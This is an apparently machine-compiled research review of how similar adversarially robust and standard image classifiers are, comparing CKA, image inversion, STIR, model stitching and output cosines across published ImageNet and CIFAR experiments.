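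Similarity between representations may matter more when an attack changes the representations directly than when it changes the input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that direct attacks on representations could transfer between fine-tuned versions of one language model, whose representations had very high cosine similarity and CKA. These models were not independently trained, and their common starting point gave them shared coordinates. The paper hypothesizes that attacks on representations need some additional property of this kind to transfer, whereas attacks on the input can transfer without it. If that also holds for image classifiers, the same altered image can fool two networks that don't have similar representations.

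## Testing overlap with images rebuilt from one network's features

Suppose one network has a neuron that responds only to cat ears, and another has a neuron that responds only to cat tails. Photographs of cats usually show both, so the two neurons are active on almost the same photographs, and a measure based on correlations scores them as nearly identical. Jones (2022) uses this example in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* to explain why CKA on ordinary pictures can overstate what two networks share. The same problem arises with other things that often appear together, such as wings and cockpits or tables and chairs.

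Ears and tails occur together on cats, so a larger sample of photographs would not help. The comparison needs pictures in which one appears without the other. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) proposed making such pictures by image inversion, which rebuilds an image from the features that one chosen network uses.

### From a seed to an inverted image

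As in the experiments by Springer and colleagues, the method alters a picture of one class, here called the seed $s$, until network $A$ represents it like a target $t$ of another class. Gradient descent changes the seed's pixels in small steps to reduce the relative distance

$$\frac{\|R_A(x')-R_A(t)\|_2}{\|R_A(t)\|_2}, \qquad \text{starting from } x'=s.$$

The final picture $x'$ is the inverted image. The researchers invert many pairs of pictures, give all the inverted images to $A$ and to a second network $B$, and compute the CKA between the two sets of representations.

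In Jones's example, the target is a cat and the seed is a toucan. If $A$ recognizes cats by their tails alone, adding a cat's tail to the toucan brings its representation in $A$ closer to the cat's, while adding ears makes no difference. The inverted image is therefore a toucan with a cat's tail, which activates the tail neuron in $A$ but not the ear neuron in $B$.

For example, if a dataset has ten equally common classes and both neurons output 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else, their correlation on ordinary photographs is 1. An inverted image has a cat's tail only when the target is a cat, and a cat's ears only when the seed is a cat. Since the target and seed never belong to the same class, the neurons never both output 1, and their correlation is −1/9. CKA between two single neurons is the squared correlation, so it falls from 1 to about 0.01.

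Jones stresses that the search has to be local. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and ResNet-50's representation has 2,048, so a vast number of images have nearly the same representation as the target. One of them is the target itself, which has the ears. A search that could end at any of these images might restore the ears, and the two neurons would look alike again.

Gradient descent from the seed avoids this because it changes only the patterns that $A$ responds to. The result is exact for a linear network, $R_A(x)=Wx$. The gradient of the squared distance is $2W^\top W(x'-t)$, which has no component in any direction that $W$ ignores. Descent therefore ends at

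$$x' = P\,t+(I-P)\,s,$$

where $P$ projects a picture onto the directions that affect $A$. Everything $A$ uses comes from the target, and everything else stays as it was in the seed. In a deep network this holds only roughly, because the patterns that affect the representation vary from picture to picture.

Jones's published code uses the settings of the original experiment, with 2,000 steps and a cap of 1,000 on the L2 distance from the seed. The cap effectively sets no limit, because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. By contrast, the experiment by Springer and colleagues with ten source networks limited the change in each colour value to 16/255.

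### Nine architectures on ImageNet

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. CKA between pairs of networks averaged 0.67 on ordinary validation images, but it was much lower on images rebuilt from the features of one network in each pair. They conclude that the networks share fewer features than CKA on ordinary images suggests.

According to Jones, making an architecture more adversarially robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, whatever the other's robustness level, both on inverted images and by several other measures. By contrast, Springer and colleagues had found that overlap with standard networks on their altered images peaked at slight robustness and then declined. The limit of 16/255 may explain part of the decline. The two experiments also used different scores, one a cosine within $B$ and the other CKA between $A$ and $B$, which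 may also contribute to the disagreement.

Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap between robust and standard networks was asymmetric. They infer that the two kinds of network have highly entangled representations. This agrees with the earlier finding that a standard network could classify many images rebuilt from a robust network, while a robust network did no better than guessing on images rebuilt from a standard one.

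### The modified universality hypothesis

Jones and colleagues conclude from these results that robust networks "tend toward a universal set of representations, regardless of architecture". This modified universality hypothesis narrows Olah and colleagues' original, which concerned neural networks in general, to networks trained under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) quotes a broad formulation under which the architecture, the random initialization and the learning parameters should not matter.

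Jones suggests that studying a single robust network could therefore reveal something about every other network. Most networks in use are not robust, so this claim requires robust networks to share features with standard ones as well as with each other. The asymmetry implies that standard networks also have many features that studying a robust network would not reveal.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mainly that similarity rises with robustness, but it can do so and still level off well short of a common representation. Jones's phrase "sufficient constraints" doesn't specify how robust the networks need to be, so a defender could attribute any remaining difference to an $\varepsilon$ that was too low. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified a robustness level and a minimum similarity.

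### Measuring what two networks ignore

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, arrived at a very similar test in the same year. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's representation as it was. A toucan with a cat's tail and a whole cat look the same to a network that uses only tails, so the difference between them is one of its invariances. To find out whether $B$ shares the invariances of $A$, Nanda and colleagues rebuild pictures from $A$ and compare how $B$ represents the originals and the rebuilt versions:

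$$\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(R_B(X),\,R_B(X')\big), \qquad R_A(X')\approx R_A(X).$$

Here $X$ is a set of pictures, $X'$ is the rebuilt set, and the sum averages over $k$ repetitions. STIR stands for similarity through inverted representations. Rebuilding starts from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 255, rather than from a photograph of another class. Nanda and colleagues report that the scores were fairly stable across random starts.

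Jones describes STIR as the same metric, but the two can give different scores. Suppose $A$ has one neuron for tails and one for wheels, which vary independently and by equal amounts, and $B$ has only a tail neuron. Pictures rebuilt from $A$ keep the tails and wheels, so $B$ represents them exactly as it does the originals, and $\mathrm{STIR}(B\mid A)$ is 1. The CKA between $A$ and $B$ on the same rebuilt pictures is 0.71, because $B$ lacks the wheel neuron. Pictures rebuilt from $B$ keep only the tails, and $\mathrm{STIR}(A\mid B)$ is 0.5.

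A perfect result means that any two pictures $A$ represents identically are also represented identically by $B$. $R_B$ is then a function of $R_A$, so anyone who knew $A$'s representation of a picture could in principle work out $B$'s. The function may be complicated, and it may discard most of what $A$ represents. Nanda and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that produces the same output for every picture. It has every invariance that any other network has, but a network whose outputs vary lacks some of its invariances.

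### Pairs that differ only in their random start

To test STIR, Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. The robust networks had a robustness level of 1 in the L2 norm. Each score uses 1,000 training images and is an average over five runs. The last column gives the share of rebuilt images that both networks assigned to the same class.

| Pictures rebuilt from | Tested in | CKA on ordinary pictures | STIR | Same class on rebuilt pictures |
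|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.562 and 0.605 | 34.7% and 52.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89.1% and 90.1% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |

On ordinary pictures, the two robust networks were slightly less alike than the two standard ones. The robust pair was more alike only on rebuilt pictures, where the standard pair's similarity score dropped by more than a third and the robust pair's stayed the same. In this experiment, the evidence that robust networks have more in common therefore comes entirely from the rebuilt pictures.

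A STIR score is not the proportion of features that two networks share. Two networks with a STIR of 0.405 agreed on only 14% of the rebuilt pictures, when guessing would give about 10%. Much of the CKA can come from grouping pictures by class, so a score of 0.93 may largely mean that $B$ still separates the rebuilt pictures by the class of their originals.

Nanda and colleagues also trained a network of intermediate robustness, using a one-step attack instead of a ten-step one. It classified 34.6% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 51.5% for the network trained with ten steps. In all three pairings, STIR was higher when the pictures came from the more robust network. The scores were 0.93 and 0.86 between the two robust networks, and 0.52 and 0.34 between the intermediate network and the standard one. These scores quantify an asymmetry like the one Jones and colleagues described.

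However, the robust networks did not overlap more with standard networks than other standard networks did. A standard ResNet-18 scored 0.51 or 0.52 on images rebuilt from a robust network, and 0.56 to 0.61 on images rebuilt from another standard one. This seems to conflict with Jones's statement that robustness raised similarity to every other architecture. The difference in image size may partly explain the conflict. If spread evenly over all colour values, an L2 change of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image alters each value as much as an L2 change of 7 on a 224 by 224 image. By this standard, Nanda and colleagues' robust networks were more robust than even the most robust ImageNet source that Springer and colleagues used, which had $\varepsilon=5$. Springer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also fell below the standard baseline at $\varepsilon=1$.

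### Different layers, datasets and architectures

For standard networks with different random initial weights, STIR was high in the early layers and fell towards the later ones, whereas for adversarially trained networks it stayed similarly high throughout. Nanda and colleagues found this contrast both in ResNets and in VGG networks, which lack the connections that let a signal skip layers in a ResNet.

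They then compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Early layers again shared more than later ones, and adversarial training raised the scores substantially in every layer. Because the two networks had learned to distinguish different classes, this suggests that some of the similarity comes from the robust training itself, regardless of the labels.

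The closest parallel to the experiment by Jones and colleagues used ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG16 and VGG19, with two random seeds each. At the penultimate layer, the ResNets scored high with one another even after standard training. After adversarial training, networks of different architectures scored high too. Pairs of one standard and one robust network scored lower. Ordinary CKA was uniformly high for networks trained the same way, so it barely reflected these differences.

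The training method affected overlap more than the modified universality hypothesis suggests. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two variants that balance accuracy against robustness differently. All three produced ResNet-18s with similar accuracy and robustness, but STIR between networks trained by different methods was generally only around 0.5. Adversarial training and TRADES overlapped more than the other pairs. Scores for VGG16 were much higher, although adversarial training and MART still overlapped less than the other pairs.

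Chance variation between training runs cannot explain the low ResNet-18 scores, since two networks trained by the same method scored above 0.93. If robustness alone determined the representation, changing the training method while keeping the robustness level should have made little difference. The low scores are the strongest evidence in the STIR experiments against the broad version of the hypothesis, in which the exact training conditions do not matter.

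Overlap also rose with more training data. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 5,000 pictures, 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, and compared each network with the one before it. With both standard and adversarial training, STIR rose in both directions and then levelled off. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of quantity, because consecutive training sets also became more similar. New pictures made up half of the second set but only a ninth of the last.

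### Pictures chosen to separate two networks

An ordinary inversion finds one of the many pictures that $A$ represents like the original. Nanda and colleagues also looked for the least favourable one by minimizing

$$\|R_A(x')-R_A(x)\|_2-\|R_B(x')-R_B(x)\|_2 .$$

The first term keeps $A$'s representation of the picture the same, and the second pushes $B$'s representation as far away as possible. STIR then fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair in the table, including a pair of robust networks that had scored 0.93 on ordinary inversions.

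Nanda and colleagues set this version aside because it is too pessimistic to rank models. That is reasonable, but the result limits what we can conclude from a high STIR. The two robust networks do not have the same invariances. They differ on pictures that an ordinary search rarely finds, so the score of 0.93 describes a typical outcome of one search procedure.

As a check on STIR, they measured how far this kind of search had to move a picture from the original. The average L2 distance was about 8.6 for the standard pair and between 16 and 17 for the robust pair, which they took as confirmation that robust networks share more invariances. The results for the mixed pair cast doubt on this interpretation. Changing the robust network's representation while keeping the standard network's fixed required a distance of 19.3, and the reverse required only 7.4, even though STIR was lower in the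 first direction. The distance seems to depend mainly on the robustness of the network whose representation has to change, because a robust network resists such changes whether or not it shares features with the other network.

### Related tests with small changes and metamers

Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, study how representations respond to slight changes in a single photograph. They apply a fixed set of changes, such as a two-degree rotation or a 2% increase in brightness, and record the direction in which each one moves the representation at a given layer. They call this set of directions a neural frame. Frame CKA combines neural frames with CKA to compare how two representations behave around the same photograph. Both networks receive the same inputs, unlike in tests that give each network different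 rebuilt pictures, but Frame CKA covers only the changes that the researchers chose.

With neural frames, Kvinge and colleagues found that raising $\varepsilon$ made networks preserve random-noise directions more and meaningful changes, such as rotations, less. This sounds odd for networks trained to resist noise, but their measure does not depend on the size of the response. They used the stable rank,

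$$r=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. A low value means that the layer has squeezed most of the changes into a few directions. Shrinking every response by the same factor leaves $r$ unchanged, so a robust network can dampen noise heavily and still keep the noise directions distinct from one another. In a standard ResNet-50, the noise directions collapsed quickly from layer to layer, while those of the meaningful changes mostly survived until the final classification layer.

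Another related test uses metamers, a term from perception research for physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Klabunde and colleagues note that an inverted image is a metamer of its target for the network that produced it. They describe a 2023 study in which Feather and colleagues found that networks could recognize metamers made from the early layers of other networks with the same architecture, and that adversarial training improved this transfer. Recognition does not depend on the particular properties of CKA, so the result supports the general pattern, but it covers only early layers and one architecture at a time.

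### When the two kinds of network see different pictures

Comparing standard and robust pairs has a weakness, because inversion produces very different images for the two. In the examples Klabunde and colleagues show from VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, images inverted from the standard versions look almost exactly like the seed, while those inverted from the robust versions ($\varepsilon=3$) contain obvious parts of the target, such as the fins and skin texture of a fish. The higher similarity of robust pairs could therefore come partly from this difference in the images.

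A standard network's inverted image can look like the seed for two reasons. The network may rely on patterns that are faint in every photograph, and a low score then correctly indicates that $B$ does not use them. Or the search may have found a faint pattern that activates $A$'s neurons for fins and skin texture but not $B$'s, as in the earlier example of the two fur neurons. Standard pairs would then look less alike than they are on natural photographs, which would exaggerate how much similarity rises with robustness.

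Robust pairs have the opposite problem. An image inverted from a robust network visibly resembles its target, so even a network that had learned nothing might represent the two similarly. Suppose that pictures vary along ten independent directions, one with a variance of 9 and nine with a variance of 1. If $A$ responds only to the strong direction, its inverted images take that direction from the target and the other nine from the seed. The CKA between the raw pixels of the targets and those of the inverted images is then $81/90=0.9$. If $A$ responds only to the nine weak directions, the CKA is just $9/90=0.1$, even though $A$ then has nine features instead of one.

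Robust representations retain much of the visible picture. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas Gomez, 2022) trained generators to reconstruct images from features, and robust features gave substantially better reconstructions than standard ones on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Inversion is still selective. In the fish example, the robust networks did not add the target's dark background to the seed. Replacing $B$ with raw pixels or an untrained network would show how much similarity the visible content produces by itself.

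The STIR results show that visible content alone cannot explain the high scores of robust pairs on CIFAR-10. If it could, standard networks should also have scored high on pictures rebuilt from robust ones. They scored 0.51, lower than on pictures rebuilt from other standard networks, while robust networks scored above 0.93.

That leaves residual noise as another possible explanation besides shared features. Nanda and colleagues started from random noise, and some of it presumably remains wherever the source network ignores it. A robust network has learned to ignore small disturbances, but the remaining noise might disrupt a standard network. Klabunde and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from photographs, and still found on three datasets that similarity on inverted images rose with robustness. But they compared only networks of equal robustness, so the more robust pairs were also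 tested on pictures with more of the target's visible content. Each experiment makes one of the alternative explanations less plausible but leaves the other open.

Jones's broader result also leaves the question open. Similarity to every other architecture would rise if robust networks used features common to all of them, but it would also rise if images inverted from robust networks contained more that any network could recognize. To separate these explanations, one could give images inverted from one robust network to two standard networks and two other robust networks. If the two standard networks agreed with each other almost as closely as the two robust ones did, most of the rise would come from the content of the images.

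## Comparing robust networks with standard ones layer by layer

Most of the scores for pairs of robust networks come from the penultimate layer, so they are little help in seeing how robust and standard networks differ in earlier layers. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare the two kinds of network at every layer.

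The experiments used CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, ImageNette and the harder ImageWoof, which contains only dog breeds. The main architecture for CIFAR-10 was WRN-28-10, a ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. The ImageNet subsets used ResNet-50. The robust networks had L-infinity robustness levels of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the ImageNet subsets. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the standard WRN-28-10 had an accuracy of 94.9%, while the robust one had 87.6%, which fell to 44.2% under attack.

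### Distant layers of the same network

Cianfarani and colleagues first compared the layers of each network with one another, using unaltered images. The standard networks had a block pattern, in which layers within a block resembled one another and differed from layers outside it. This pattern almost disappeared in the robust networks, where even layers far apart were similar. This happened on all three datasets.

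The blocks faded gradually as the robustness level rose from 2/255 to 16/255. Wider networks kept slightly more of the pattern, but width made little difference at high robustness levels. Cianfarani and colleagues infer that robust training is a harder task that takes up more of a network's capacity, so the layers specialize less. Alternatively, a few strong directions may persist through all the layers of a robust network and dominate CKA, while the layers still differ in weaker features.

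Results from two other measures count against this second explanation. Procrustes similarity, which relies less on the strongest directions, and SVCCA, which gives equal weight to the main directions of each layer, both showed the same increase in similarity between distant layers. However, Cianfarani and colleagues compared only layers within one network, and they tested only ResNet-18 because the two measures take more computing time.

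### A robust network beside a standard one

Cianfarani and colleagues compared robust networks directly with standard ones and found very low similarity. The table gives the CKA between the final feature layers of WRN-28-10 networks trained at different L-infinity levels.

| | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ε = 0) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
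| ε = 2/255 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| ε = 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Similarity falls steadily as the difference in robustness level grows. The network with $\varepsilon=2/255$ was closer to the standard network than to the one with $\varepsilon=16/255$. Robust networks therefore do not form a single group by this measure, and a claim that they converge has to specify the robustness level. The division between standard and robust networks was sharper with L2 perturbations. The standard network's similarity to the robust ones ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, while the robust networks had similarities of at least 0.66 with one another.

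The low scores in the first row may exaggerate the difference. Cianfarani and colleagues also trained networks to resist Gabor noise, a wave-like pattern laid over pictures. One such network classified 93.1% of clean test pictures correctly, almost as many as the standard network, yet the CKA between the two was only 0.07. Two classifiers this accurate group most pictures into the same ten classes, which should produce a much higher score. The cause may be the few dominant pictures that Nguyen and colleagues found in very wide standard networks. Comparing two standard WRN-28-10 networks would have shown whether this happened here, but the published scores include only one standard network per comparison.

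Results from ResNet-18, a smaller architecture, suggest that the gap exists there too but is narrower. At an L2 robustness level of 1, Cianfarani and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.26 between robust and standard networks. Nanda and colleagues measured 0.54 at the same level with ResNet-18, and 0.97 between two standard networks.

Cianfarani and colleagues also compared networks of different widths on ordinary pictures. Standard networks differed in their early layers and resembled one another in deeper ones. Robust networks showed the opposite pattern and agreed least near the output, where the modified universality hypothesis has most of its support. This is consistent with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that robust pairs outscored standard ones only on rebuilt pictures.

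The two methods also give different results when comparing training recipes. Cianfarani and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training and TRADES produced very similar representations in a Wide ResNet. On rebuilt pictures, STIR was only around 0.5 between ResNet-18s trained in these two ways. The architectures differ, but CKA on ordinary pictures may have failed to detect a difference between the recipes.

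### Overfitting in the deep layers

The deep layers of a robust network can also change a great deal during training. Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and compared each layer with its final state. The first two of the three blocks were close to their final state after ten epochs. In the robust network, the loss on attacked validation pictures began to rise after about 30 epochs while the training loss kept falling, which is a sign of overfitting. By the end, the network correctly classified 98.2% of attacked training pictures but only 44.2% of attacked test pictures.

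Once overfitting began, the deep layers' representations moved away from those at epoch 30, passing through states that also differed from the final ones. The early layers hardly changed. The narrowest network stayed stable at every robustness level, and the pattern disappeared under TRADES. For wide networks with ordinary adversarial training, the similarity of two penultimate layers may therefore depend on when training stopped. A low score between two robust networks could come from overfitting, even if both had learned the same robust features earlier.

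### Clean and adversarial versions of the same picture

CKA can also compare how a single network represents pictures before and after an attack. In the standard networks, the two representations were almost identical in up to the first third of the layers, and their similarity then declined to nearly zero at the output. In the robust networks, the similarity stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

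Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, extended this comparison to other training methods. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised learning and two kinds of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent related pictures alike and unrelated pictures differently. The first kind uses no labels and treats two altered copies of a picture as related, while the second uses labels to decide which pictures are related. With all three methods, standard networks represented clean and adversarial pictures differently, especially near the output, and robust networks represented them alike. Stronger attacks during training made the representations of clean and adversarial pictures even more similar.

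Ghofrani and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training leads to a "universal set" of representations. But the comparison measures invariance within one network. Suppose network $A$'s single neuron detects ears, network $B$'s single neuron detects tails, and no allowed perturbation affects either neuron. The CKA between clean and attacked pictures is then 1 in both networks, but the CKA between $A$ and $B$ is 0 on a set of pictures in which ears and tails vary independently. Adversarial training also optimizes for this invariance directly by penalizing a network whenever a perturbation changes its answer, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked.

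Ghofrani and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, comparing the layers of networks trained with different methods. Standard networks were dissimilar beyond the lower layers, and adversarial training made them noticeably more alike. However, they describe this dissimilarity in standard networks for adversarial pictures. An attack scatters the late representations of a standard network, so two standard networks could score low on attacked pictures even if they represented clean ones in the same way.

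### Joining two half-networks

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Cut network $f$ after layer $i$ and network $g$ after layer $j$, and connect the first part of $f$ to the second part of $g$ with a small map $T$:

$$h(x)=g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the front network and $g$ is the end network. Their weights stay fixed, and only $T$ is trained. In image classifiers, $T$ usually multiplies the channels at every position by the same matrix and adds constants. It can rotate, stretch and drop directions, but it cannot compute much by itself. If the stitched network classifies pictures about as well as the originals, researchers call the two representations functionally similar.

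*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways of finding $T$. Task loss matching trains $T$ so that the stitched network's outputs are correct or match the end network's. Direct matching does not use the outputs and instead brings $T(f_{\le i}(x))$ as close as possible to $g_{\le j}(x)$, the end network's own representation of $x$.

### Which robust and standard layers fit together

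Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, used task loss matching to join robust and standard ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, cutting the networks after each of the eight residual blocks in turn. The two robust networks had 84.6% and 80.2% accuracy on clean images, and 56.7% and 52.1% under attack. The main standard network had 90.7% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

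With $T$ trained on clean images, every combination worked at every depth. The stitched network's accuracy on clean images fell between those of the two original networks or exceeded both. Its accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, depended on where the cut came. With a standard front network, robustness disappeared if the cut came after the first few blocks. With a robust front and a standard end, the stitched network stayed robust if the cut came late.

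Joining two robust networks in this way also destroyed robustness when the cut came in the first half. The same thing happened when Balogh and Jelasity joined a robust network to itself. In that test, adding $T$ raised accuracy on clean images and lowered robustness at almost every depth. The features on both sides were identical, so the training of $T$ caused the loss of robustness. A similar loss between two different robust networks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their features are incompatible.

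They therefore trained $T$ adversarially as well. The table summarizes the results when half of the training loss came from attacked pictures.

| Front network | End network | Early cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | keeps accuracy and robustness | keeps both |
| Standard | Robust | keeps accuracy and some robustness | keeps accuracy only |
| Robust | Standard | loses some accuracy and most robustness | keeps both |
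| Standard | Standard | loses accuracy, gains no robustness | keeps accuracy only |

The first few layers of a standard network evidently carry some robust information that a robust network can use. By the middle of the network, that information is gone or is in a form that $T$ cannot recover. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that robust and standard networks differ most in the middle, after the initial processing of the image and before the classes have separated clearly. They found similar patterns in ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet and on three other datasets, but each of these results comes from a single run.

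### Late layers and class labels

The late layers of a standard network could replace those of a robust network with no loss of robustness, even though they had not been trained to handle adversarial images. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the labels, which lead both kinds of network to cluster images by class near the output. The remaining layers then only have to separate ten clusters.

If this is right, the late layers should also be interchangeable between networks trained on different pictures. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with ten classes, one for each digit. They joined the front of a CIFAR-10 network to the last few layers of an SVHN network and trained $T$ on CIFAR-10. The combined network classified animals and vehicles without losing accuracy, and the reverse combination worked too. $T$ only had to send each cluster of animals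 or vehicles to a region that the SVHN layers classify as a digit, which it could do even though cats and threes have no distinctive visual features in common.

At the penultimate layer, the argument becomes exact. Let $r$ be the front network's representation, $V$ the end network's final weight matrix and $c$ its constants. If the stitch computes $Tr+b$, the logits are

$$V(Tr+b)+c=(VT)\,r+(Vb+c).$$

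With ten classes, $V$ has ten rows. If these are linearly independent, a suitable $T$ can make $VT$ equal to any matrix with ten rows. The stitched network can therefore become any linear classifier of $r$, whatever the end network has learned. Successful stitching shows only that a linear classifier can separate the classes in the front network's representation, which is true of every accurate network by construction. Balogh and Jelasity note that Jones and colleagues also stitched robust networks, but only at this layer.

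Class labels also affect CKA. With ten equally common classes, only about a tenth of image pairs share a class. Cianfarani and colleagues found that these pairs still contributed a large part of the CKA score, and that their share was larger in deeper layers.

Shared labels do not fully explain the similarity between robust networks. Standard networks have the same labels and still scored lower on rebuilt pictures, and adversarial training raised STIR even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. But shared labels make the penultimate layer a poor place to look for shared features, and similarity in earlier layers would be more informative.

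### Where CKA and stitching disagree

Under both CKA and stitching, early layers are in some respects more alike than middle ones. The first third of a standard network represents clean and attacked images similarly, and its first few layers can pass some robust information to a robust network. The two methods give conflicting results at the end of the network. The CKA between a robust and a standard network can be as low as 0.12 there, yet joining the front of a robust network to the end of a standard one preserves accuracy and robustness.

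The results conflict because CKA and stitching ignore different properties of the representations. Suppose two networks represent the ten classes in the same way, but one also has a very strong direction for the colour of the background. This direction would dominate that network's CKA table and lower the score, but the map $T$ can delete it, so it would not harm the stitched network. Two networks can therefore share useful features and be stitched successfully even when their CKA is low and their representations differ overall.

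### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

Stitching can succeed even when the two networks have no relevant feature in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed this with handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained one network to recognize the colour of blank patches and another to recognize the shape of grey digits. They then joined the colour network to the digit network and trained $T$ on the patches, giving each colour the label of a digit. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on the patches, which contained no shapes.

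Smith and colleagues then removed the front network. They chose ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce 6,000 examples per class. The stitch connected these to the digit network too. The end network needs only ten separable groups, and $T$ can map each group to activations for which that network gives the right answer. Smith and colleagues also point out that a failed stitch proves little, because training may not have found a good map.

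Balogh and Jelasity identified a related problem in a later paper, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and checked how often each measure ranked the correct layer as most similar. The correct layer was the layer itself within a single network, or the layer at the same depth when comparing two networks.

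| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

When measured by task loss matching, many layers were more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that $T$ learns to produce activations that the end network classifies correctly but would never compute from a real picture. Such activations would resemble adversarial examples inside the network. This possibility casts some doubt on their earlier results, which relied on task loss matching. It casts less doubt on the failures to preserve robustness, because a stitch that could produce such activations and still failed probably lacked the information it needed.

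### Stitching with rebuilt pictures

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, combined stitching with the rebuilt pictures that Nanda and colleagues used for STIR. They rebuilt each training picture from the front network and trained $T$ on these pictures to reproduce the end network's outputs or internal activations. Then they measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities matched the end network's on ordinary test pictures. If the front network ignores something that the end network responds to, the end network's responses to the rebuilt pictures will be wrong, and $T$ will learn the wrong map.

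One test of the method used a front network trained on CIFAR-10 images that each contained a coloured pixel indicating the class. Without the pixel, this network did barely better than chance. Ordinary stitching still gave a high similarity between its deep layers and those of a normal CIFAR-10 network, but the similarity fell to chance when the test used reconstructed images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues then compared robust and standard ResNet-18s again. Ordinary stitching had made the two kinds look compatible on clean pictures, but rebuilt pictures showed clear mismatches. Pairs of robust networks matched best in every comparison. Robust pairs also matched better than standard pairs in VGG-16, in two sizes of vision transformer and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Athanasiadis and colleagues regard this as support for Jones and colleagues' claim that robust networks converge.

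This is better evidence than ordinary stitching can provide, but as with STIR, leftover noise in the rebuilt pictures may disrupt the end network. As a check, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained $T$ on the rebuilt pictures with the correct labels, and it performed much as in ordinary stitching. The rebuilt pictures therefore still contain what the front network needs to recognize the class. But this training never uses the end network's responses to the rebuilt pictures, so it cannot show whether noise distorts those responses.

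## Retesting the convergence claim on outputs and other datasets

If robust networks learn the same features, they should produce similar outputs for the same images. Outputs are easier to compare than representations because each output coordinate corresponds to the same class in every network. Two studies have compared the outputs of robust networks in detail. One found that robust networks resemble one another closely, while the other found that they agree less often than standard networks. Part of this difference comes from how each study measured similarity.

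### The cosine between two logit vectors

Even with shared coordinates, a plain cosine between logits can mislead. Suppose two networks sort pictures into three classes, and for one picture their logits are (2, 0, −2) and (−2, 0, 2). The cosine is −1, and the networks do disagree sharply. The first gives the first class a probability of 0.87, the second a probability of 0.02. Now add 10 to every logit:

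$$\cos\big((12,10,8),\,(8,10,12)\big)=\frac{96+100+96}{\sqrt{308}\,\sqrt{308}}=\frac{292}{308}\approx 0.95 .$$

The predicted probabilities have not changed, because the added constant $a$ cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}}=\frac{e^a\,e^{z_c}}{e^a\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) shows that a logit vector can grow longer without the prediction becoming more confident, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding a large enough constant to any two logit vectors also brings their cosine similarity close to 1, because it shifts both in the same direction, which is (1, 1, 1) with three classes.

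Training does little to discourage such a shift. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that nothing in the training of a softmax classifier pushes it to relate the shift to the picture's content. The shift may still be small in practice. According to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), logits should be roughly centred around zero in the last phase of training. This is less certain for robust networks, because many of them still misclassify a good share of their training pictures when training stops.

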